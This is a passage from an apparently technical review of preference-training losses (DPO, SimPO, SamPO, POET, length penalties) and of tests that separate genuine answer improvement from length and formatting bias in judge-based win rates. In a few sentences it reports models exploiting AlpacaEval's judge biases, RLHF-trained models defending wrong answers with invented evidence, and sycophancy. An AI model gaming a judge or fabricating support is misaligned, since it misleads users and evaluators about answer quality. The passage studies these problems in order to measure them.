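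All eight losses could share much of the bias $B$, so their gains over the SFT model aren't eight separate confirmations that the answers improved, just as with Qu and colleagues' eleven methods. Averaging over losses removes this shared bias no better than averaging over seeds does.

Comparisons between losses need equal tuning because tuning can change the results more than the choice of loss does. The original versions of ORPO and ASFT have no $\beta$. Adding one and tuning it raised the length-controlled win rate at 8B by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT, whereas the four pairwise losses differ by only 1.4 points. Researchers who tune their own method and leave the others at their defaults could easily report a lead that disappears under equal tuning.

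Heavy tuning inflates the best score, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. If 24 settings were equally good and the noise was 1 point, the best run would on average score about 2 points above its true level. A rerun with a new seed would lose that advantage, so a slightly lower score is to be expected. Unlike $B$, this error can therefore be detected by rerunning the training.

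At 8B, ORPO's best run out of 24 scored 28.3%, the highest of any loss, but its three best runs averaged only 25.7%. DPO's best run scored 26.8%, and its three best averaged 26.2%. ORPO may have beaten DPO only on the best run because of luck, or because it depends more on finding the right setting.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also ran the comparison without a judge, using preference pairs of maths solutions and six maths benchmarks with checkable answers. With Qwen 2.5 14B, the SFT model averaged 24.0%, the pointwise losses about 31% and the pairwise losses 31.5% to 32.8%. Preference training clearly helped, and the advantage of pairwise losses shrank to 1.5 points. The standard deviations over four seeds are below 0.7 points, but the seeds seem to cover only the sampling of answers from one trained model, not the variation between training runs. Because the pairs are maths solutions, these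 results are weak evidence about whether the gains on UltraFeedback came from better answers.

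## Losses and data changes that reduce length and formatting bias

A plain rerun keeps whatever length or format bias the pairs contain. To test whether length explains a gain in win rate, researchers can keep the pairs and change the loss so that extra length no longer lowers it. If the gain disappears along with the extra length, length probably caused it, but if the gain survives, it came from something else, such as better content or a different style.

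The test is imperfect because a new loss usually changes other things too, such as how far the model moves from its starting point. Most published comparisons also include only one training run per loss.

### A length penalty inside DPO

Park and colleagues started from the RLHF objective and charged the model a price $\alpha$ for every token. The model now maximises the average of $r(x,y) - \alpha|y|$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens, minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. The exact solution has the same form as before, with the penalised reward in the exponent:

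$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,(r(x,y) - \alpha|y|)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Solving for the reward moves the penalty to the other side:

$$r(x,y) = \alpha|y| + \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

$Z(x)$ cancels within a pair, as it does in ordinary DPO, which leaves the length-regularised loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,] + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big).$$

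The length penalty has a plus sign because the two terms together have to account for the labeller's choice. If the chosen answer is longer, the length term already accounts for part of that choice, so the model has less to learn from the pair.

With $\alpha = 0.01$, a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens longer starts with a gradient weight of $\sigma(-1) \approx 0.27$, while one whose chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter starts with 0.73. Ordinary DPO starts both at 0.5. In the earlier example, where the longer answer wins 55% of the time, this difference is enough to reverse the push towards longer answers.

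Researchers have to pick $\alpha$, because the method does not estimate how biased the labellers were. In the 55% example, the labellers' preference is about 0.002 per token. An $\alpha$ of 0.002 would make the model neutral about length, and anything higher would train it to prefer short answers. The exponent divides $\alpha$ by $\beta$, so the same $\alpha$ is ten times as strong at $\beta = 0.05$ as at $\beta = 0.5$.

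The paper reports its settings inconsistently, so anyone repeating the experiment should check them. The runs use $\beta$ values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, but the text twice describes results for $\beta = 0.01$, probably a misprint for 0.1. For TL;DR, the text gives $\alpha$ as 0.2 and 0.5, while a figure caption gives 0.02 and 0.05. The smaller values are far more plausible. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a pair whose chosen summary is 14 tokens longer than the rejected one would start with a weight of 0.001, so training would ignore most pairs in which the chosen summary is longer.

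At the same $\beta$, the penalty made answers much shorter. The win rate rose slightly on HH-RLHF and fell slightly on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant. The judge was GPT-4, which tends to favour long answers, so the extra length from ordinary DPO seems to have done very little to improve the answers.

In the main result, penalised runs at $\beta = 0.05$ and (probably) 0.1 produced answers about as long as those from runs at $\beta = 0.5$, but their win rates were higher by close to 20% on HH-RLHF and 15% on TL;DR. Chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large, even with only 256 test prompts.

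This comparison changes $\beta$ as well as the penalty, and the runs with a small $\beta$ had moved further from the reference model. The result suggests that moving further can improve something other than length, but it does not mean that adding the penalty to an existing recipe raises the win rate by 20%.

Other tests of the penalty found smaller effects. Meng and colleagues tuned it on four starting models. With a Mistral 7B SFT model and UltraFeedback, ordinary DPO made answers 62% longer and raised the length-controlled win rate from 8.4% to 15.1%. The penalised version made them 46% longer and raised the win rate to 17.4%. On the other three models, the penalty changed the length by less than 4% and the length-controlled win rate by less than a point.

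These small changes in length are puzzling because Meng and colleagues tried penalties of 0.05 and above, at least five times the $\alpha$ that Park and colleagues used for HH-RLHF. Park and colleagues also saw only a small change when they trained Phi-2 on UltraFeedback, where an $\alpha$ of 0.05 shortened the answers by less than 3% and the MT-Bench score was 6.50 instead of 6.48.

Lu and colleagues also tried the penalty with Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF and got answers averaging 246 tokens, compared with 250 for DPO. This contradicts Park and colleagues' result for the same model and data. But the table gives the same average, 246.28, for an unrelated method, so the figure may be a copying error.

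### Dividing by length

Another approach is to average the log-ratios over tokens instead of adding them up. This gives length-normalised DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{h(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{h(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right]\right).$$

If every token in both answers has the same log-ratio $c$, both averages equal $c$ and the margin is zero, whatever the lengths. The model can no longer lower the loss just by making all the tokens of long answers more probable. The averages are small (a total log-ratio of 5 over 300 tokens averages 0.017), so $\beta$ has to be much larger than in ordinary DPO.

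SimPO also divides by length, but it drops the reference model and scores an answer by its own average log-probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

Here $\gamma$ is a target margin by which the chosen answer's score should exceed the rejected one's.

Dividing by length matters even more without a reference model. Log-probabilities are negative and add up, so if tokens average $-1$, a 300-token answer totals $-300$ and a 200-token answer totals $-200$. If the longer answer is the chosen one, the model would have to make up a difference of 100 to rank it first by total, which it can do by making long text in general more probable.

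Meng and colleagues tested length normalisation by removing it from SimPO and adding it to DPO. They trained the Mistral SFT model on the original UltraFeedback pairs and Mistral Instruct on pairs of its own responses. In the table, LC stands for length-controlled win rate.

| Loss | Mistral SFT: LC (%) | Mean characters | Mistral Instruct: LC (%) | Mean characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 1,477 | 26.8 | 1,808 |
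| DPO divided by length | 21.0 | – | 21.7 | – |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 1,868 | 32.1 | 2,193 |
| SimPO without division | 11.9 | 2,345 | 19.1 | 2,067 |

Dividing by length helped DPO with the original pairs and hurt it with the regenerated ones. Meng and colleagues point out that the original pairs have a strong length bias, while the chosen and rejected answers in the regenerated pairs are about equally long. This fits the idea that dividing by length corrects a bias in the data and does little good when that bias is absent. The starting models also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length bias.

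In the SimPO rows, dividing by answer length must do more than keep answers short. Without it, answers from the SFT model were a quarter longer and much worse, often with long repetitive passages. Answers from Mistral Instruct were 6% shorter without it, but the length-controlled win rate still fell by 13 points.

SimPO doesn't reliably keep answers short. In three of Meng and colleagues' four settings, its answers were 13% to 26% longer than DPO's. With Mistral Instruct, its length-controlled win rate is lower than its raw one (32.1% against 34.8%), although Meng and colleagues say it is consistently higher and argue from this that SimPO barely exploits length. A higher length-controlled win rate is also weak evidence for that claim, because the correction raises the score of any model that writes shorter answers than GPT-4 Turbo.

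### Fifteen-token answers that win

Length normalisation can fail badly, as Lu and colleagues found when they trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF with several losses. They used GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with the SFT model's.

| Loss | Mean tokens | Win rate against SFT model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 250 | 74.5 |
| SamPO | 113 | 82.8 |
| DPO plus fine-tuning on chosen answers | 41 | 86.1 |
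| SimPO | 15 | 78.9 |

Many of SimPO's answers left out necessary content. In one example, the preferred reply offers to send some links, and SimPO's reply is just "Sure!" SimPO still beat DPO on win rate. Lu and colleagues suspect that the judge favoured such answers because it had to pick one of the two answers it was shown.

The competing replies were also weak. A 256-token limit probably cut off many of DPO's replies mid-sentence, which would have lowered its score. The SFT model was small, and some HH-RLHF prompts try to provoke harmful replies, so a short reply with no content may often have been the less bad option. On TL;DR, where a summary needs content, SimPO's 32-token summaries won only 33% of comparisons.

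SimPO may have collapsed to short answers because dividing by length gives each token of a short answer more influence. A token in a 15-token answer counts ten times as much as one in a 150-token answer. Stock replies such as "Sure!" can also have a high average probability, and SimPO has no reference model to limit how far training shifts the model towards them.

Here, a judge known to prefer long answers still gave a high win rate to answers that were far too short, so a low average length in a rerun does not prove that a gain came from better content.

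### Comparing equal numbers of tokens

SamPO keeps the sum over tokens but gives both answers the same number of terms. Let $h_t(y)$ be the log-ratio of token $t$, and let $k = \min(|y_w|, |y_l|)$ be the length of the shorter answer. SamPO draws $k$ token positions at random from each answer, $S_w$ and $S_l$, and uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SamPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_{t \in S_w} h_t(y_w) - \sum_{t \in S_l} h_t(y_l)\Big]\Big).$$

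The shorter answer contributes all its tokens, and the longer one contributes a random sample of the same number of tokens. If the answers have 300 and 200 tokens, both sums have 200 terms.

The log-ratios of $k$ sampled tokens add up, on average, to $k$ times the answer's mean log-ratio. SamPO's margin is therefore the length-normalised margin multiplied by $k$, plus sampling noise. Lu and colleagues also tried a version without the noise, which multiplies the averages by the mean length of the two answers. They prefer sampling because averaging smooths out the differences between tokens.

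Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, keep the *first* $k$ tokens of each answer instead of a random sample. Their method, POET, cuts both answers to the length of the shorter one and then applies an ordinary loss. For DPO, this gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{POET}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{k} \big[h_t(y_w) - h_t(y_l)\big]\Big).$$

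The beginning is kept because a model writes from left to right, so a bad opening can spoil the whole answer. DPO gives the opening no extra weight. Xiao and colleagues cut the answers in 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs at various points, had SFT models complete them, and scored the results with the reward model ArmoRM. Completions that began from the chosen answer scored higher than those that began from the rejected one, even when the cut came very early, and the gap grew more slowly as the openings got longer.

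The method therefore assumes that the part it cuts off matters little. That assumption fails for the earlier pair about freezing rice, where the chosen answer is the rejected one plus advice on storage and reheating. The two texts are identical once cut to equal length, so the model learns nothing about the advice.

Xiao and colleagues checked how often this might happen by having a model complete the shortened answers. The preferred answer stayed ahead in 91% to 99% of cases. This is only partly reassuring, because the completion can restore the missing advice, but the training loss never includes it. The 98.5% figure also comes from pairs that ArmoRM had originally ranked, and ArmoRM did the checking too.

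The results with DPO are nevertheless impressive, especially on the original UltraFeedback pairs. Each cell shows DPO first and DPO with POET second.

| Starting model | Preference pairs | LC (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B SFT | Original | 13.9 → 29.5 | 11.2 → 22.1 | 1,513 → 1,442 |
| Llama 3 8B SFT | Original | 16.9 → 28.4 | 14.4 → 21.4 | 1,644 → 1,403 |
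| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Regenerated | 65.9 → 70.4 | 63.3 → 58.2 | 1,998 → 1,615 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | Regenerated | 78.4 → 79.7 | 76.1 → 72.2 | 2,026 → 1,756 |

With the Mistral SFT model, POET doubled the win rate while making answers 5% shorter, so longer answers can't explain the improvement. The judge was DeepSeek-V3, so GPT-4's bias towards models trained on its own labels can't explain it either. A style that both GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 rate highly could still have contributed.

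With the regenerated pairs, the length-controlled win rate rose but the raw one fell by four or five points. Llama 3 8B Instruct also dropped from 36.3% to 29.1% on Arena-Hard. Xiao and colleagues attribute the lower raw win rates to the judge's preference for long answers. That may be right, but the truncation could also have removed useful content from the training pairs, and these scores can't separate the two explanations.

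POET's effect also depends on how much the two answers differ in quality. In three tests with SimPO on Llama 3 8B, it raised the length-controlled win rate by 2 to 3 points when the gap was moderate or large, but lowered it by 2.8 points when the gap was small. POET can also make answers longer, as it did with SimPO on the two SFT models, where length grew by 8% and 11%.

### What survives on the same pairs

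The results so far come from different models and judges. Lu and colleagues ran most of these losses on one starting model, Tulu2-13B-SFT, with the same UltraFeedback pairs and one seed per loss. They call Park and colleagues' penalty "Length-normed DPO", although it doesn't divide by length. The last column is the average score on their five benchmarks with checkable answers.

| Loss | Mean tokens | Raw win rate (%) | LC (%) | Benchmarks |
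|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 262 | 5.1 | 10.0 | 49.7 |
| DPO | 372 | 10.7 | 15.0 | 52.8 |
| DPO with length penalty | 250 | 7.5 | 13.4 | 52.6 |
| DPO with scaled averages | 283 | 9.2 | 14.5 | 52.4 |
| SamPO | 339 | 11.8 | 17.6 | 53.0 |
| SimPO | 336 | 5.2 | 7.8 | 50.5 |

The length penalty is the most informative row because it removed the growth in length. The model trained with it gave slightly shorter answers than the SFT model, yet kept 93% of DPO's gain on the benchmarks and about half of the raw win-rate gain, measured in log-odds. The scaled averages kept about 80% of the raw win-rate gain with only 21 extra tokens.

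Between a fifth and a half of DPO's improvement on the judge's test seems to have depended on longer answers. A quite different method, based on Tülu 2's length-matched scores, gave an overlapping estimate of a third to a half. Both estimates are rough, since a raw win rate near 10% has a standard error of about one point and the losses may differ in more than length.

SamPO had the best win rates in this group, but its answers were still 77 tokens longer than the SFT model's. Its lead over DPO on the raw win rate is within sampling error. Its length-controlled lead of 2.6 points is more promising, but *BA-DPO* later tested both methods on MultiPref and found that SamPO's answers were no shorter than DPO's.

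SimPO did badly here, losing 11 points on GSM8K and ending with a length-controlled win rate below the SFT model's. Lu and colleagues used a $\gamma$ of 0.3, whereas Meng and colleagues used 1.0 to 1.6 when they trained on these pairs with other SFT models. The result is therefore better evidence of how sensitive SimPO is to its settings than of whether dividing by length works.

Lu and colleagues also tested SamPO with human judges instead of an LLM judge. They trained a model based on Qwen1.5 72B on about 480,000 preference pairs, and 30 annotators marked its answers as acceptable or incorrect.

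| Model | Reading comprehension (%) | Logical reasoning (%) | Role-play (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 81.3 | 69.5 | 59.1 |
| DPO | 85.3 | 73.3 | 57.4 |
| SamPO | 87.5 | 83.6 | 63.6 |

Each task had 500 to 1,000 prompts, so the ten-point lead in reasoning is well beyond sampling error. Annotators may like long answers too, but length should matter less when they only judge whether an answer to a logic question is acceptable. This result is some of the best evidence that a length correction can improve content, though it comes from a single run on data other than UltraFeedback.

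### The cost in maths

Several of these losses appear to damage mathematical ability. In Meng and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 68.7% on GSM8K before preference training, then 49.8% after training with DPO, 43.9% with the length penalty and 50.7% with SimPO.

Most of this drop may come from how the model was tested. Lu and colleagues scored the released SimPO model at 72.9%, against 75.1% for the starting model. Meng and colleagues themselves mention a chat template mismatch as a possible cause.

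A common remedy is to add an SFT term to the loss, which keeps the chosen answers probable. Meng and colleagues tried this with SimPO on pairs ranked by ArmoRM. The term raised the score on GSM8K, a maths benchmark, from 55.7% to 64.1%, but lowered the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 53.7% to 41.4%.

### Deleting formatted pairs or separating format from quality

None of these losses targets formatting, so the model still learns a preference for lists and bold text from the labels. *BA-DPO* found that a strong length penalty can even increase the use of Markdown. To reduce format bias, Zhang and colleagues changed the reward model that labels the pairs.

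The researchers first tried deleting every pair in which either answer contained bold text or a list, which removed 57% of the pairs, mostly because lists are common. They also built a reward model with separate outputs for quality and format, adapting a method that some of them had earlier used for length.

During training, the two outputs add up to the total reward, $r = r_Q + r_F$. The loss for a batch is

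$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) + \lambda\,\big(|\rho(r_Q, n)| - \rho(r_F, n)\big),$$

where $n$ counts the bold passages or list items in each answer and $\rho$ is the correlation across the batch. (The full version computes the correlation term separately for the chosen and rejected answers.) The first term fits the labels. The second pushes the quality output's correlation with formatting towards zero and the format output's correlation towards one. After training, only the quality output is used for scoring. The paper names the format output at this point, but that is probably a slip, since the published scores show almost no format bias.

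Bold text is so rare that many batches contain none, which makes the correlation meaningless. Zhang and colleagues therefore grouped the pairs with formatting together and skipped the correlation term for batches without any. When they corrected for bold text alone with $\lambda = 0.1$, the grouping raised accuracy on ordinary chat pairs from 84% to 98%.

They measured format bias with the matched pairs described earlier, and accuracy with RewardBench, a set of preference pairs for testing reward models. They left out RewardBench pairs in which only one answer had bold text or a list.

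| Reward model | Bold preferred (%) | List preferred (%) | Chat (%) | Hard chat (%) | Safety (%) | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0 | 92.5 | 98.3 | 71.4 | 83.1 | 85.1 |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0 | 52.5 | 92.2 | 64.4 | 75.5 | 81.4 |
| Two outputs | 50.5 | 53.0 | 97.2 | 72.8 | 82.9 | 89.7 |

Both approaches removed almost all of the format bias. Deletion lowered average accuracy by 6 points, while the two-output model was about a point more accurate than the ordinary model.

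Zhang and colleagues conclude that filtering isn't enough. The comparison would be stronger with a third model trained after deleting a random 57% of the pairs. Without it, we can't tell whether the model did worse because it lost the formatted pairs or because it had less than half the data. The practical lesson is the same for anyone with a fixed public dataset, since deleting the formatted pairs shrinks the dataset either way.

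The two-output model, like style control, treats every link between formatting and quality as bias and corrects only for features that someone has chosen to count.

These tests cover the reward model, not a chat model trained on its labels. In Zhang and colleagues' DPO runs, lists became more common even with a labeller that barely favoured them.

### Length normalisation in recent models

Most developers of open models have adopted the simplest correction, dividing by length. *Tulu 3* did so in 2024. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) lists length-normalised preference optimisation as the second of three post-training stages, after supervised fine-tuning and before merging several models into one. The LFM2 models have 350 million to 8.3 billion parameters and run on phones and laptops, where long answers are slow to generate. *Limite 1B*, from November 2026, also averages the log-ratio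 over tokens.

This popularity is weak evidence that the normalisation improves answers. Liquid AI reports that its 2.6B model scores 79.6% on IFEval and 82.4% on GSM8K, but those scores reflect the whole training process. A second run on the same pairs with ordinary DPO would show how much the normalisation adds.

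## Evidence that separates better answers from a repeated artifact

When people read a higher win rate as a sign that a model has become better aligned, as they often do, they could mean several things by "aligned". They could mean that the model agrees with the preference labels, which researchers can check by counting how often its implicit reward is higher for the chosen answer in held-out pairs. They could mean that users like the answers, which votes and ratings measure. Or they could mean that the answers are more correct and honest, which researchers can only check against an outside standard of truth.

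A model can improve in one of these respects and not in another. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which RLHF taught models to defend wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked evidence. Human evaluators approved of more answers, but the answers were hardly more correct. An AlpacaEval win rate, which uses GPT-4 Turbo as the judge in place of users, comes closest to measuring what users like and is only indirect evidence of correctness.

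### Length as a preference and as a cue

Whether length bias is a fault depends on what the term means. People favour longer answers too, which is why AlpacaEval's designers originally did not correct for length. If users like detail, a model that learns to provide it has learned a real preference. Removing length bias can also do harm. In another experiment that *Reward Bias Substitution* cites, two methods of removing it from a reward model more than doubled the model's failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

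The opposing view is that length is a cue that stops indicating quality once models optimise for it. Suppose that in ordinary chat data the longer of two answers is the better one 60% of the time, because writers with more to say write more. A judge who favours longer answers will be right more often than chance. Now suppose a model learns to add 100 words to every answer, even when it has nothing to add. Its answers are nearly always the longer ones, so length no longer helps to identify the better answer, but the judge still rewards it.

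Dubois and colleagues describe something like this happening to AlpacaEval after it became a public leaderboard. AI systems could then exploit the judge's biases to a degree that the researchers think human biases would probably not have allowed.

Both views can be right about the same dataset. UltraFeedback's chosen answers average 198 words and its rejected ones 175. These labels are some evidence that a little more detail is welcome, but hardly any that twice as much would be. A small increase in length after DPO may therefore be a correctly learned preference, while a doubling goes far beyond anything the labellers compared.

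### Why another win rate adds little

A rerun that reproduces a gain in win rate is good evidence that the gain was not luck. It is much weaker evidence that the content improved, because we would also expect a gain caused by length or style to recur. The table gives a worked example with invented probabilities.

| Explanation of the first gain | Probability before the rerun | Chance that the rerun shows a similar gain | Probability after it does |
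|---|---|---|---|
| Better content | 40% | 95% | 51% |
| Length and style | 40% | 90% | 48% |
| Luck | 20% | 5% | 1% |

Each value in the last column is the product of the two middle columns divided by the sum of those products, 0.75. Luck is now very unlikely, but the other two explanations are still almost equally probable. Their *likelihood ratio*, the chance of the result under one explanation divided by its chance under the other, is only $0.95/0.90 \approx 1.06$. Even ten successful reruns, treated as independent, would give a ratio of about 1.7, which would raise the probability of better content from 50% to 63%.

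Now suppose that an exact-answer benchmark has a 60% chance of showing a clear rise if the content improved and a 15% chance if only length and style changed. A clear rise would then have a likelihood ratio of 4 and increase the probability of better content from 51% to about 81%. If there were no clear rise, the probability would fall to about 33%.

In practice, gains usually come from a mixture of better answers and a repeated artifact, and nobody knows these probabilities precisely. The example still shows why one well-chosen test can be more informative than many reruns. The two explanations can predict different results on several tests.

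| Test | Expected result if content improved | Expected result if only length and style changed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-answer benchmark | Score rises | Little change | Covers only tasks with checkable answers |
| Human ratings at matched lengths | Raters prefer the trained model | No preference | Formatting and tone can still differ |
| Judge unrelated to the labeller | Gain persists | Gain shrinks if the new judge has other tastes | Most judges share some biases |
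| Independently collected pairs | Gain appears even if chosen answers are no longer than rejected ones | Gain follows the length gap in the pairs | Label quality also differs |
| Starting model told to write more | Falls short of the trained model | Matches the trained model | Extra text may add information |

### Exact-answer scores in the Tülu 2 rerun

Lu and colleagues tested their Tülu 2 models on five benchmarks with checkable answers. On GSM8K, a maths answer is correct only if it matches the reference answer exactly. TruthfulQA has 817 multiple-choice questions that test whether a model recognises true statements, and PiQA has two-choice questions about everyday physics. The last row shows the run with Park and colleagues' length penalty. The mean token counts are for the AlpacaEval answers.

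| Model | Mean tokens | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA | PiQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 262 | 40.56 | 37.17 | 33.78 | 81.39 | 55.53 |
| Released DPO model | 382 | 42.99 | 42.45 | 41.86 | 81.28 | 56.07 |
| DPO rerun | 372 | 43.44 | 43.17 | 39.66 | 81.66 | 56.08 |
| DPO with length penalty | 250 | 40.71 | 45.80 | 39.66 | 80.85 | 55.85 |

The rerun gained 2.9 points on GSM8K, 6.0 on IFEval and 5.9 on TruthfulQA. Length can't easily explain all of these gains, because a model can't pick the right option on a multiple-choice test by writing more. Scores on PiQA and MMLU hardly changed, so there is little sign that DPO added general knowledge.

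IFEval is a less clean test because some of its instructions ask for a minimum number of words. But the penalised model gained even more on IFEval than the rerun did, while writing slightly less than the SFT model on AlpacaEval. It also matched the rerun's TruthfulQA score. The gains on IFEval and TruthfulQA evidently did not depend on longer answers.

The GSM8K gain is weaker evidence because it is only about one and a half standard errors and almost disappeared under the length penalty. If it is real, longer working may have made more of the answers correct.

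Part of the gain on TruthfulQA may come from training on the test questions, because Cui and colleagues took some of UltraFeedback's prompts from TruthfulQA. The score could also have risen because the model shifted towards the wording of the true options, for example if they tend to be more cautious.

After DPO on the same pairs, Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers stayed the same length and its win rate with the judge barely changed. Its TruthfulQA score still rose from 36.5 to 40.4, and its average over the five benchmarks rose from 61.1 to 62.8. A model can therefore improve on checkable tasks without writing longer answers or winning more often.

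Exact-answer scores and win rates can move in opposite directions. When Lu and colleagues added an SFT term to the DPO loss for the same Llama model, IFEval rose from 49.4 to 65.8, while the raw win rate fell from 22.6% to 20.2%. Exact-answer gains are good evidence that some content improved, but they can't be used to work out how much of a win-rate gain came from that improvement.

### Human ratings, other judges and other pairs

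The human ratings of the 72B model are also relevant to this question if one compares DPO with the SFT model instead of SamPO. DPO raised the scores for reading comprehension and logical reasoning by about 4 points each, but lowered the role-play score by almost 2.

If the raters had mainly rewarded longer or more polished answers, role-play should have benefited at least as much as logic questions, because it leaves more room for taste. Better content explains the pattern more naturally, but the evidence isn't strong. Each difference has a standard error of roughly 2 to 3 points, and Lu and colleagues don't describe any attempt to match the answers' lengths.

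A more direct test would be to have people compare the SFT and DPO models' answers to the same prompt, using only pairs of nearly equal length. This could understate the improvement, because the prompts on which the two models write equally long answers may be the ones where DPO changed the answers least. Sampling several answers from each model for each prompt and matching those by length would help.

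Changing the judge is a cheaper test. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends a judge that is independent of the specification behind the reward, because one that shares the specification will repeat its mistakes. For models trained on UltraFeedback, this rules out GPT-4 with a similar scoring rubric. A judge from another company may still score long answers higher, so its measured biases matter more than which company made it. In Soumik's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 did not reward padding, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did. If most of a DPO gain came from padding, the gain should be much smaller with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, at least with the same judging instructions.

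Independently collected pairs are useful mainly when their chosen answers aren't longer than their rejected ones, because a second dataset with longer chosen answers could produce the same artifact. Skywork-Preference would be a better choice, since its chosen answers are 12% shorter than its rejected ones. If DPO on those pairs raised the win rate while shortening the answers, length could hardly be the cause.

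Meng and colleagues' regenerated pairs come fairly close to this test. The pairs had almost no length gap, and DPO raised the win rate without lengthening the model's answers, so length was probably not the main cause of the gain. But the prompts came from UltraFeedback, so the pairs were not fully independent.

### A control that only writes longer

If length were enough to produce DPO's gain, prompting a model to write more, without further training, should produce a similar gain. Dubois and colleagues ran a rough version of this experiment when they used verbose prompts to test length control. The prompts multiplied the odds of winning by 1.8 for GPT-4 Turbo, 1.7 for Claude 2.1 and 1.5 for Mixtral, but only 1.1 for Alpaca 7B. The Tülu 2 rerun multiplied the odds by 2.2.

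None of the six models gained as much from the instruction as Tülu 2 gained from DPO. Alpaca 7B, whose starting win rate is closest to Tülu 2's, gained the least, perhaps because a weak model has less to add. The comparison is rough because the instruction may have lengthened answers by more or less than DPO did, and extra detail can be useful.

The ideal control would be to instruct the starting model, Tulu2-13B-SFT, to write about 370 tokens per answer and score it on AlpacaEval. If its raw win rate rose from 5% to nearly 11%, length would be enough to explain DPO's gain. If it rose only to 7%, most of that gain would need another explanation. A second control would be to train the model on the same pairs, relabelled so that the longer answer is always the chosen one. Any gain from those labels could not come from GPT-4's judgments of quality.

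It also helps to compare models that write equally much. On HH-RLHF, Lu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with ordinary DPO and with iterative DPO. Both models averaged about 250 tokens, but GPT-4 preferred the first to the SFT model 74% of the time and the second only 53%. A judge that looked only at length would have given them similar scores. (The 256-token limit makes this less tidy, since it hides how much each model would have written.)

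On TL;DR, iterative DPO and iterative SamPO both had a win rate of 73.6%, although their responses averaged 67 and 50 tokens respectively. Again, something other than length must have affected the verdicts.

### When a length penalty moves the bias

Another possible control is to remove the extra length from a model's answers, but this can change other features of the answers too. *Reward Bias Substitution* uses its title phrase for corrections that reduce one bias and push the model towards another. For example, a model pushed to write shorter answers might drop its hedges. Earlier work found that reward models give higher scores to confident-sounding answers, which would further encourage this change.

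The researchers tested this with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on UltraFeedback's prompts for 600 steps, with four answers per prompt and a Skywork reward model. They then subtracted a length penalty from the reward:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{|y|}{100},$$

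where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran four seeds at each value.

To test factual accuracy, they asked the model 1,000 open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA and had it state its confidence in each answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the answers against the reference answers. The calibration error below is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

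| Measure | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

With the larger penalty, the model wrote less and did as well as before on MMLU, but it lost 15 points on TriviaQA and became slightly more confident. Its confidence also predicted correctness less well, with AUROC falling from 0.72 to 0.65. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes. The correction would have looked successful on length and multiple-choice accuracy alone.

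This matters for the Tülu 2 evidence, where TruthfulQA, PiQA and MMLU were all multiple-choice. A set of exact-answer tests should include some where the model has to produce facts itself.

The experiment is better evidence of harm than of the proposed mechanism. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points, so most of the increase in calibration error came from lower accuracy. The researchers did not test whether the reward model's bias towards confidence caused the change, or whether the penalised models refused more questions. TriviaQA accuracy at $\lambda = 8$ also has a wide 95% interval, from 0.29 to 0.52.

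The larger penalty, $\lambda = 8$, removed 34 tokens, although reinforcement learning without a penalty had added only 12. At $\lambda = 4$, the answers were about as long as before training, and the 4-point drop in TriviaQA accuracy was within the noise. Undoing the growth in length may therefore be fairly safe, but shortening answers well below their starting length is risky.

Penalising length could also encourage sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whatever the facts. Eight models gave 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. After adjusting for the model and the prompt, answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In the GRPO runs, however, the length penalty had no clear effect on how often the model abandoned a correct answer under pressure from the user.

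### What fixed test answers cannot show

Developers often test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, such as the pairs in RewardBench. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score from such a set can establish, in general, whether the correction will remove a bias, move it elsewhere or overcorrect. This holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer, because training depends on the answers that the model being trained tends to write, and these may differ from the test answers.

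The proof uses a small example in which every answer has three features: length, confidence and quality. Only quality matters, but the reward model adds up all three. The correction removes length, so the new reward is confidence plus quality.

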